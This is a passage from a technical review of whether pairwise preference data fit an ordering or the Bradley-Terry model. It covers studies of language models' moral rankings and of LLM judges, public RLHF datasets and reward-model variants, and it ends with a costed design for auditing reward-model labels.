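| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.078; 4.9 | 0.021; 4.1 | 0.024; 1.6 | 0.017; 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.026; 3.9 | 0.019; 2.0 | 0.012; 2.0 | 0.017; 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.086; 1.9 | 0.041; 1.0 | 0.028; 1.0 | 0.024; 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.033; 1.0 | 0.031; 1.0 | 0.011; 3.1 | 0.011; 1.0 |
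| OLMo 3 7B | 0.092; 2.4 | 0.077; 1.0 | 0.058; 3.5 | 0.063; 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.039; 2.8 | 0.055; 4.5 | 0.038; 1.9 | 0.030; 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.086; 2.9 | not reported; 3.0 | 0.017; 1.0 | 0.0002; 1.1 |

In eight cells the mixture uses just one ordering, although the test rejected SST in all of them. A single Bradley-Terry model with coin flips satisfies SST, so the fitted mixture can't explain the violations in those cells. The violations may occur because some pairs are harder to compare than others, or because of the biases in the prompts.

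The mixture is more convincing where it predicts held-out pairs better than a single Bradley-Terry model does. Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted their shares from the rest. The improvement was largest for half-lives and car dilemmas. For jokes and cities, the mixture helped little or not at all, even though the fits for most language models used several orderings. Four of the fits failed the convergence checks. Two others came close to the maximum of five orderings, and in simulations the method was less accurate with five.

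Fitting a set of answers can require several orderings even when the answers don't reflect several sets of values. City populations have a correct ordering, but DeepSeek-R1 14B often gave inconsistent answers about Denver. In what Chawla and colleagues call structured confusion, two of the model's fitted orderings, with a combined weight of 41 per cent, put Denver third among the 50 cities, while the ordering with the most weight put it 41st.

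They also fitted the mixture to the Moral Machine experiment's human votes on the car dilemmas. The largest component, with 59 per cent of the weight, tends to spare children and pregnant women. A second, with 26 per cent, tends to spare doctors, executives and people obeying the law, at the expense of children and pregnant women. The remaining 15 per cent resembles neither. The effective number of orderings was 2.57. The paper reports no SST test for these votes.

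The weights don't measure shares of voters, because the analysis doesn't link votes by the same person and so can't distinguish a fixed minority from people who each answer differently on different occasions. Comparison probabilities alone also don't determine a mixture, and the result depends on assuming that each component follows Bradley-Terry. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could produce the same result and that no independent evidence has validated the components.

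### Whether language models rank moral principles

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested WST directly. They queried five models between January and April 2026, with reasoning switched off. Each question described two wrongs in a sentence each, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying exam answers, and asked which was morally worse. The descriptions came in six sets, from the most to the least severe, and each set contained one violation of each of seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and physical care. Each model saw every pair within a set in both orders, which gave 60 choice sets of 21 pairs.

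Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the start of its answer, rather than sampling repeated answers. This gives an exact comparison probability for each pair, so the analyst can check WST without a statistical test. An analysis of sampled answers has to allow for chance. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) does this by using Bayes factors to compare WST and a mixture of orderings with an unrestricted model.

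| Model | Sets that satisfy WST, of 12 | One ranking followed with probability at least 0.9 on every pair | Sets that fit a mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total, of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

If a coin flip decided the majority on each pair, only 0.24 per cent of sets would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity (WST), so the models' choices are far from random. But 24 sets fit no utility ordering, and sampling error can't be the reason.

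The low count for mixtures is harder to interpret. If a model always chooses x over y and y over z, a mixture of rankings requires it to choose x over z every time, so even choosing x with probability 0.95 is a violation. Some sets failed this check even though the choices on every pair agreed with a single ranking at least 90 per cent of the time.

Swapping the order of the two descriptions changed whether weak stochastic transitivity (WST) held in 8 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, and changed either the ranking or the triples that violated WST in 26. Grok's ranking in the fourth set almost reversed. Position bias can hide a preference cycle as well as create one, so these changes also weaken the results in which WST held.

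When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both WST and the mixture condition, with similar rankings. They regard this as an artefact of averaging and say that these rankings match none of the individual sets, but GPT-5.2's average ranking is identical to its ranking in both versions of the fourth set. Their warning about averages still seems sound, because Gemini's average fits a mixture even though none of its 12 sets does.

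The results apply only to answers given without reasoning. Wasson and colleagues also did not check whether the models associate each description with the intended principle. This doesn't affect whether an ordering of the descriptions exists, but it makes the rankings of principles uncertain.

### Language models as judges

A language model's verdicts on other models' answers can replace human labels in evaluation or training. Jahan and colleagues tested three language models as judges of long answers to questions, asking for each verdict three times and taking the majority. GPT-4o (2024) violated transitivity in 4.7 per cent of cases, Llama 4 Scout (2025) in 12.2 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) in 15.3 per cent. These models are now old, so the rates may not apply to current judges.

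The judges' rates are also not directly comparable with the 25 per cent of triples that form loops under coin-flipping. Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as testable only if the first two verdicts form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. If B beats both A and C, they exclude the triple. Every loop is therefore testable, but a triple without a loop is testable only if the shared answer, B, ranks in the middle. If the answers appear in random positions, this happens a third of the time, so coin-flipping would violate transitivity in half the testable triples. Under the same assumption, the judges' rates correspond to loops in about 1.6, 4.4 and 5.7 per cent of all triples.

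Jahan and colleagues don't report how many triples these rates are based on or estimate how many loops noise would cause. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a better design to study language models' own choices between films. It compares the loop rate with rates from choices simulated with coin flips and with a fitted Bradley-Terry model, using the same pairs and the same number of labels per pair.

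GPT-4o's preferences contained fewer loops than those of the other two judges, but it agreed with the human label only slightly more often, 69 per cent of the time compared with 68 per cent for each of the others. A judge can rank answers consistently by a standard that people don't share, such as length. When GPT-4o disagreed with people, it chose the longer answer in 248 cases and the shorter one in 171.

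Loops among verdicts can still distort an evaluation. Many evaluations compare each new model with only one baseline model. An early 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, cited by Chawla and colleagues, found that non-transitive verdicts made the resulting ranking depend on the choice of baseline.

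## Auditing the data behind a reward model

Nobody seems to have tested whether human labels on individual responses fit an ordering, partly because of how developers collect those labels. The test needs labels on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where the pairs form a loop, and the collection method must allow the labels to contradict one another. Few public preference datasets meet both requirements.

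### What public datasets can test

Each record in Anthropic's HH-RLHF holds a conversation with two replies, one marked chosen and the other rejected. A single pair can't form a loop, so it fits both an ordering and the Bradley-Terry model whatever the raters prefer. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) describes this as the usual case in reward modelling. Raters typically see each response in only one comparison, so N responses come with about N/2 labels. An analyst should still check whether prompts recur, since several records with the same prompt might together form a loop.

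The data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, have more pairs per prompt. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, quote its developers as saying that raters ranked between four and nine responses, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. Pairs taken from a ranking can't form a loop, so these pairs fit an ordering by construction. Xiao and colleagues think loops are possible because they know of no rule that a rater must give a strict ranking, but the passage they quote describes raters ranking the responses.

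For each prompt, UltraFeedback contains four responses and a language model's ratings of them on several dimensions. If a developer builds pairs from the ratings on one dimension, or from the average across dimensions, the response with the higher number always wins, so these pairs cannot form a loop either.

HelpSteer2 also uses ratings, but from people. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), three to five raters judged each of its 12,000 pairs, and their preferences diverged on 24 per cent of the pairs. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), the scores were released without rater identities or direct comparisons, and as averages over raters, which can't show how the raters differed.

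MultiPref comes closest to what a test needs. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that it has 10,461 pairs for 5,323 prompts, with each pair labelled by two experts and two crowdworkers from a pool of 227 people. *RE-PO* (2025) notes that it also identifies the raters. But it averages slightly under two pairs per prompt, and the smallest loop needs three. Four labels per pair are also too few to certify an ordering, even if they all agree. If raters were evenly split on a pair, all four labels would favour a given response with probability 1/16, which is above a 5 per cent significance level.

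MultiPref can be used to test whether experts and crowdworkers have the same comparison probabilities. The two-sample test of Rastogi and colleagues needs at least two labels per pair from each group, which is what MultiPref provides. Dropping ties, which make up about 26 per cent of the labels that *ResponseRank* used, leaves many pairs below that minimum. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) leaves ties out and uses the remaining labels to estimate the fraction of raters who prefer each response. With four labels, that fraction has a standard error of up to 25 percentage points.

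Arena votes provide many labels per item, but the items are whole language models, not individual responses. Sun and colleagues cite 1.7 million votes on 130 models, so each model appears in over 26,000 votes on average. A loop among the models needn't mean a loop among the responses to any one prompt. Suppose three models rank, from best to worst, A-B-C on coding prompts, B-C-A on mathematics and C-A-B on fiction, and each topic makes up a third of the votes. The responses to every prompt then have a consistent ordering, but in the combined votes A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

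A stable ranking of models can also hide disagreement about responses. *Whose Gold?* reports that the two experts who labelled a MultiPref pair disagreed 50.1 per cent of the time. This figure presumably includes cases where one expert chose a tie and the other a preference, since two independent binary labels disagree at most half the time on average. Yet switching between expert and crowdworker labels did not change the ranking of the six models.

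| Design | Example | What an analyst can test within a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One pair per prompt | HH-RLHF | Nothing |
| One rater's ranking, split into pairs | InstructGPT | Nothing |
| Ratings turned into pairs | UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 | Nothing about an ordering |
| Several raters, but few pairs per prompt | MultiPref | Whether rater groups agree |
| Votes on whole models | Chatbot Arena | Nothing; weak stochastic transitivity and Bradley-Terry are testable only for models |

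### What a neural reward model adds

A reward model computes each response's score from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, so labels on one prompt affect the scores on others. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained on such embeddings can approximate the true differences in reward, given enough labels. Their proof assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and that reward varies smoothly with the embedding.

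Sharing scores across prompts makes some misfits visible even with one pair per prompt. Suppose responses come in three styles, and raters prefer style A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.7. Each prompt contributes one pair, so no single prompt contains a loop. A network that scores only the style would give all three the same score. It would then predict an even split on pairs kept out of training, although raters choose one style over the other 70 per cent of the time.

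A more flexible network could fit the same data by letting each style's score depend on the prompt. It might score A above B on the prompts where raters compared those two, and C above A on others. So poor predictions on held-out pairs might mean that Bradley-Terry is wrong, that the network is too simple, or that it was trained on too few labels. Good predictions don't establish an ordering, because the held-out pairs may contain no loops.

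In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show how large the errors from other causes can be. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback pairs that they had relabelled with an existing reward model.

| Training data | Correct on test pairs |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 74.0% |
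| PKU-SafeRLHF | 74.8% |
| SHP | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 82.2% |

The test labels came from scalar scores, so they fit an ordering perfectly, but the models still got 18 to 26 per cent of the pairs wrong. Pukdee and colleagues attribute much of the variation to connectivity, their term for how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test. Connectivity was lowest for the two datasets that emphasise safety. A developer who saw only the error rates might wrongly blame them on intransitive preferences.

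### Comparing scalar and pairwise models

Another way to look for loops is to compare a Bradley-Terry reward model, which cannot represent them, with a model that can. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give each response a vector instead of a single score. In two dimensions, the log-odds that one response beats another are proportional to the sine of the angle between their vectors. Three vectors spaced 120 degrees apart therefore form a loop in which each response beats the next. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of the vector model.

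*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a scalar score to this general model to make a hybrid. Both groups trained on about 80,000 pairs and measured accuracy on RewardBench or its harder successor. The table gives the best result among the vector sizes they tried.

| Benchmark and base model | Bradley-Terry | General model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | 74.85 | 82.29 | not tested by Zhang and colleagues |
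| RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 90.56 | 91.90 | not tested by Zhang and colleagues |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

These results are weak evidence about human preferences. A scalar score could in principle get every item right, both on RewardBench, where a model must score a better response above a worse one, and in tests where it must pick the correct answer from four. Loops in the test data therefore can't explain any gain, which could instead come from, for example, the extra parameters or easier training. The gain also shrinks from 7.4 points to almost nothing as the base model and benchmark change. The hybrid's 0.85-point advantage at 8B is hard to interpret because removing a single design detail changed its score by up to 0.97 points, and sometimes raised it.

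Zhang and colleagues also used the two kinds of reward model to train a language model. With the 2B reward models and an existing training method, the language model trained with the general model had a higher win rate after three rounds, 45.6 per cent against 42.1. But its responses were longer, and after a correction for length its win rate was lower, 36.1 per cent against 40.0.

The general model's clearest advantage is on loops that Zhang and colleagues built themselves. They combined UltraFeedback's ratings for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction-following so that the preferred responses formed cycles. The general model got every test pair right, while Bradley-Terry got between 50.0 and 62.9 per cent. A scalar score can match at most two of the three pairs in a loop, so Bradley-Terry could not have exceeded 66.7 per cent, though Zhang and colleagues compare its results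 to random guessing. The experiment shows that the general model can learn loops, but not how often raters' preferences contain them.

### What training recovers when the assumption fails

Developers usually fit the Bradley-Terry model without testing whether it holds. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when it doesn't, training with unlimited data finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones. They measure closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is how much worse one set of probabilities predicts the labels than the true set does. Each pair counts in proportion to how often raters compare it.

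In a simulation, a set of Bradley-Terry preferences was altered so that the model no longer fitted them but its best-fitting scores stayed the same. Training on 131,072 labels came close to those scores for both the original and the altered preferences. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones. More labels can't remove the part of the error that comes from the model's poor fit.

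A developer can change which response gets the top score by changing how often raters compare each pair, even if the raters' preferences stay the same. In Xing's example, A beats both B and C, but B beats C by a large margin. The fit ranks B first if raters compare all pairs equally often, but ranks A first if they compare A and B twice as often as the other pairs.

Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition under which Bradley-Terry must hold. Treat each label as a winning and a losing response to a prompt. If, for any given prompt, the winner and the loser are statistically independent, Bradley-Terry fits exactly. The score of a response y to a prompt x is then

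r(x, y) = ln [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of y appearing as the winner and as the loser. A developer could create this situation by drawing "good" responses from one language model and "bad" ones from another, independently. But the score would then measure which model probably wrote the response, which may not match what raters prefer.

The condition is less useful as a test. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that strong dependence between winner and loser is a sign that Bradley-Terry doesn't fit, for instance when someone writes the winner by editing the loser. But they prove only that if Bradley-Terry fits, some independent distribution has the same comparison probabilities, and the actual data need not be independent. Suppose three responses are equally good and raters compare every pair equally often. Bradley-Terry holds with equal scores, but winner and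 loser are dependent because no response is compared with itself. Dependence may therefore reflect only which pairs the developer chose to compare. Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that independence is also difficult to test for data as complex as text.

### When majority preferences survive

Training a reward model can respect majority preferences even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. If every pair has the same number of labels and each response has its own score, the fitted model ranks responses by Borda count, which is the sum of a response's probabilities of beating each of the others. In Xing's example, A's total is about 1.20 and B's is 1.28, so B ranks first.

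Xiao and colleagues show that the problem disappears if every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label. The fitted scores then rank responses by their number of wins. If the labels fit a strict ranking, the scores reproduce it, and a response that wins all its comparisons comes first. Xiao and colleagues offer this as an explanation for RLHF's success.

That explanation seems too generous, because the "majority" in their result is a single recorded label. If 60 per cent of raters prefer one response to another, the label goes against the real majority 40 per cent of the time. The result also requires labels on all pairs, which most datasets lack, and a separate score for each response. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training can go against majority preferences if the number of labels varies between pairs or if the reward is a linear function. Micha also reports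 the linear case.

When each pair has several labels, they propose replacing those labels with the majority label before training. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by a majority. In Xing's example, A has two such wins, B has one and C has none, so the fit gives the correct order. But a majority of 51 per cent counts as much as one of 99 per cent. The method also depends on the majorities being right, and with three or four labels per pair, many will be wrong.

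### When the order of the scores is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities, because its job is to find the best response. If a system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, any increasing transformation of the scores gives the same choice. A wrong logistic curve is then harmless, provided the fitted order is right. Sun and colleagues propose an ordinary classifier as an alternative to Bradley-Terry.

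The argument depends on two assumptions, that a true utility exists and that raters are more likely to choose correctly when the gap in utility is larger. Together these imply strong stochastic transitivity, and therefore the ordering that an audit is meant to test.

Their mathematical guarantee is also too weak for most preference data. It applies only to a model that agrees with more than 85 per cent of labels. To guarantee the right order for even half of all pairs, the model would have to agree with over 98 per cent, which is impossible if raters often disagree. The order may well be right at lower levels of agreement, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

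Score differences matter when a developer uses reinforcement learning. The usual objective rewards a high average score and penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point. The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If two responses are equally likely at first, β is 1 and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. Doubling all the scores keeps the order but raises the ratio to 7.4.

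Differences between scores also matter when a developer adds scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety, or when training improves responses to some prompts at the expense of others. A wrong curve can then change the result even if every response is in the right order.

Even if a utility model fits the data well, the differences between its utilities may not measure differences in quality. Xing points out that a comparison probability near 1/2 may mean that two responses are almost equally good, or that one is much better in a way few raters notice. Repeated labels can't distinguish these cases, but response times might. Xing analysed 31,854 choices in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The average response took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. A choice by itself contained almost no information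 about the size of the gap. The task involved perception rather than preference, so the result may not apply to judgments of text.

### An audit in steps

Existing datasets can't answer the main questions, so an analyst who wants to know whether reward-model data fit an ordering has to collect new labels. A practical design is:

1. Sample prompts at random from those used to train the reward model, or from those that users are expected to send.
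2. Draw four responses to each prompt from the language model that the developer intends to train.
3. Collect repeated labels on all six pairs. Assign raters at random, randomise the display order, and let each rater label a given pair only once. Record the rater, the display order and the response time.
4. Compare groups of raters chosen in advance. If they differ, test each group separately as well as together.
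5. Test whether each prompt's four responses fit an ordering, using Toyoda's test to certify it and the older likelihood-ratio test to look for violations.
6. Test the logistic form on each prompt and on all prompts together.
7. Compare the reward model's scores with the majorities that are clear enough to be significant on their own.

Four responses give four triples to check for loops and three independent ways to depart from Bradley-Terry, since the model fits six pairs with only three free score differences. Three responses would give only one of each. Five would raise the number of pairs from six to ten.

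Step 3 needs many raters. If each rater labelled all six pairs for a prompt, labels on the same pair would still be independent, but labels on different pairs might not be. In an extreme case, where raters' answers on two tied pairs are perfectly correlated, the false certification rate would rise from 5 to about 7 per cent. Spreading each rater's comparisons over different prompts avoids this problem and also keeps raters from choosing answers just to be consistent with their earlier ones.

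After step 5, each prompt is certified, violated or undecided, and the analyst should report all three groups. Many prompts may be undecided, because four responses from the same language model are often similar in quality, and near-ties among three of them make certification almost impossible.

Step 7 directly measures what a developer cares about, namely how often the scores contradict a clear majority.

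### What the audit costs

The number of labels needed depends mostly on the margins. The table gives estimates of how many labels are needed for an 80 per cent chance of certifying a true ordering of four responses at the 5 per cent level. The estimates use a normal approximation and assume that the better response wins with the same probability in every pair.

| Probability that the better response wins | Labels per pair | Labels per prompt | Labels for 100 prompts |
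|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1,240 | 7,440 | 744,000 |
| 0.60 | 310 | 1,860 | 186,000 |
| 0.65 | 135 | 810 | 81,000 |
| 0.70 | 72 | 432 | 43,200 |

At two minutes per comparison, 186,000 labels would take 6,200 hours. MultiPref's 41,844 labels would be enough for about 22 prompts at a probability of 0.60. Testing two groups of raters separately requires twice as many labels.

A small pilot can help the analyst choose the right row. If two different raters label each pair, they are expected to disagree on 48 per cent of pairs when the better response wins with probability 0.60, and on 42 per cent when it wins with probability 0.70. Using the pilot to drop prompts with close responses makes the audit cheaper, but the results then apply only to prompts that would pass the same filter. The final test should then use fresh labels, because the analyst used the pilot labels to select the prompts.

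If none of 100 prompts had an ordering, a test at the 5 per cent level could still certify about five of them. To limit the chance of even one false certification to 5 per cent, the analyst can test each prompt at the 0.05 per cent level. This raises the critical value from 4.23 to about 13.1. At a probability of 0.60, it also raises the number of labels needed per pair from 310 to about 640.

This correction is unnecessary if the analyst only wants to know what proportion of prompts have an ordering. The test certifies a prompt without one at most 5 per cent of the time, so if C is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt is certified, the proportion with an ordering is at least (C − 0.05)/0.95. For example, if the test certifies 80 of 100 randomly chosen prompts, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that C is at least 0.72, and therefore that at least 71 per cent of all prompts have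 an ordering. This calculation treats the results for different prompts as independent, which is less accurate if the same few raters label them all.

Rejecting Bradley-Terry can be far cheaper. Suppose the better response wins with probability 0.60 in every pair, which fits an ordering but not Bradley-Terry. The analyst can calculate the likelihood-ratio statistic for each of 100 prompts and add them up, which gives a test with 300 degrees of freedom. About 16 labels per pair, or 9,600 in total, would give an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the model. Certifying the orderings on the same prompts takes about 19 times as many. (With so few labels per pair, the analyst should set the threshold by simulating labels from the fitted models.)

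This test shows that Bradley-Terry fails on some prompts, but not which ones. To identify them, the analyst needs enough labels to test each prompt separately. With the 310 labels per pair collected for certification, a test on a single prompt would detect this misfit about 86 per cent of the time.

### Which conclusions extend to other prompts

The estimated proportion of prompts with an ordering applies to the population the analyst sampled from, but it doesn't show whether any particular unsampled prompt has one. If the test certified all 100 sampled prompts, the analyst could conclude that at least 97 per cent of prompts in the population have an ordering. A developer with a million prompts could still have up to 30,000 whose responses fit no ordering.

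This conclusion requires random sampling. If the analyst picks prompts that seem clear or important, the results apply only to those prompts. A random sample from a training set also provides little information about users' prompts if they differ from the training prompts, so an analyst interested in both should sample from both.

The estimate holds only for sets of four responses drawn the same way, with similar raters and instructions. Larger sets contain more triples, so they are more likely to include a loop.

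The choice of language model is especially important in reinforcement learning, because training often shifts the model towards responses that were rare in the audit, and the reward model then has to score them. An analyst can repeat the audit with responses from the trained model, ideally on the same prompts, to see whether the proportion with an ordering has changed.
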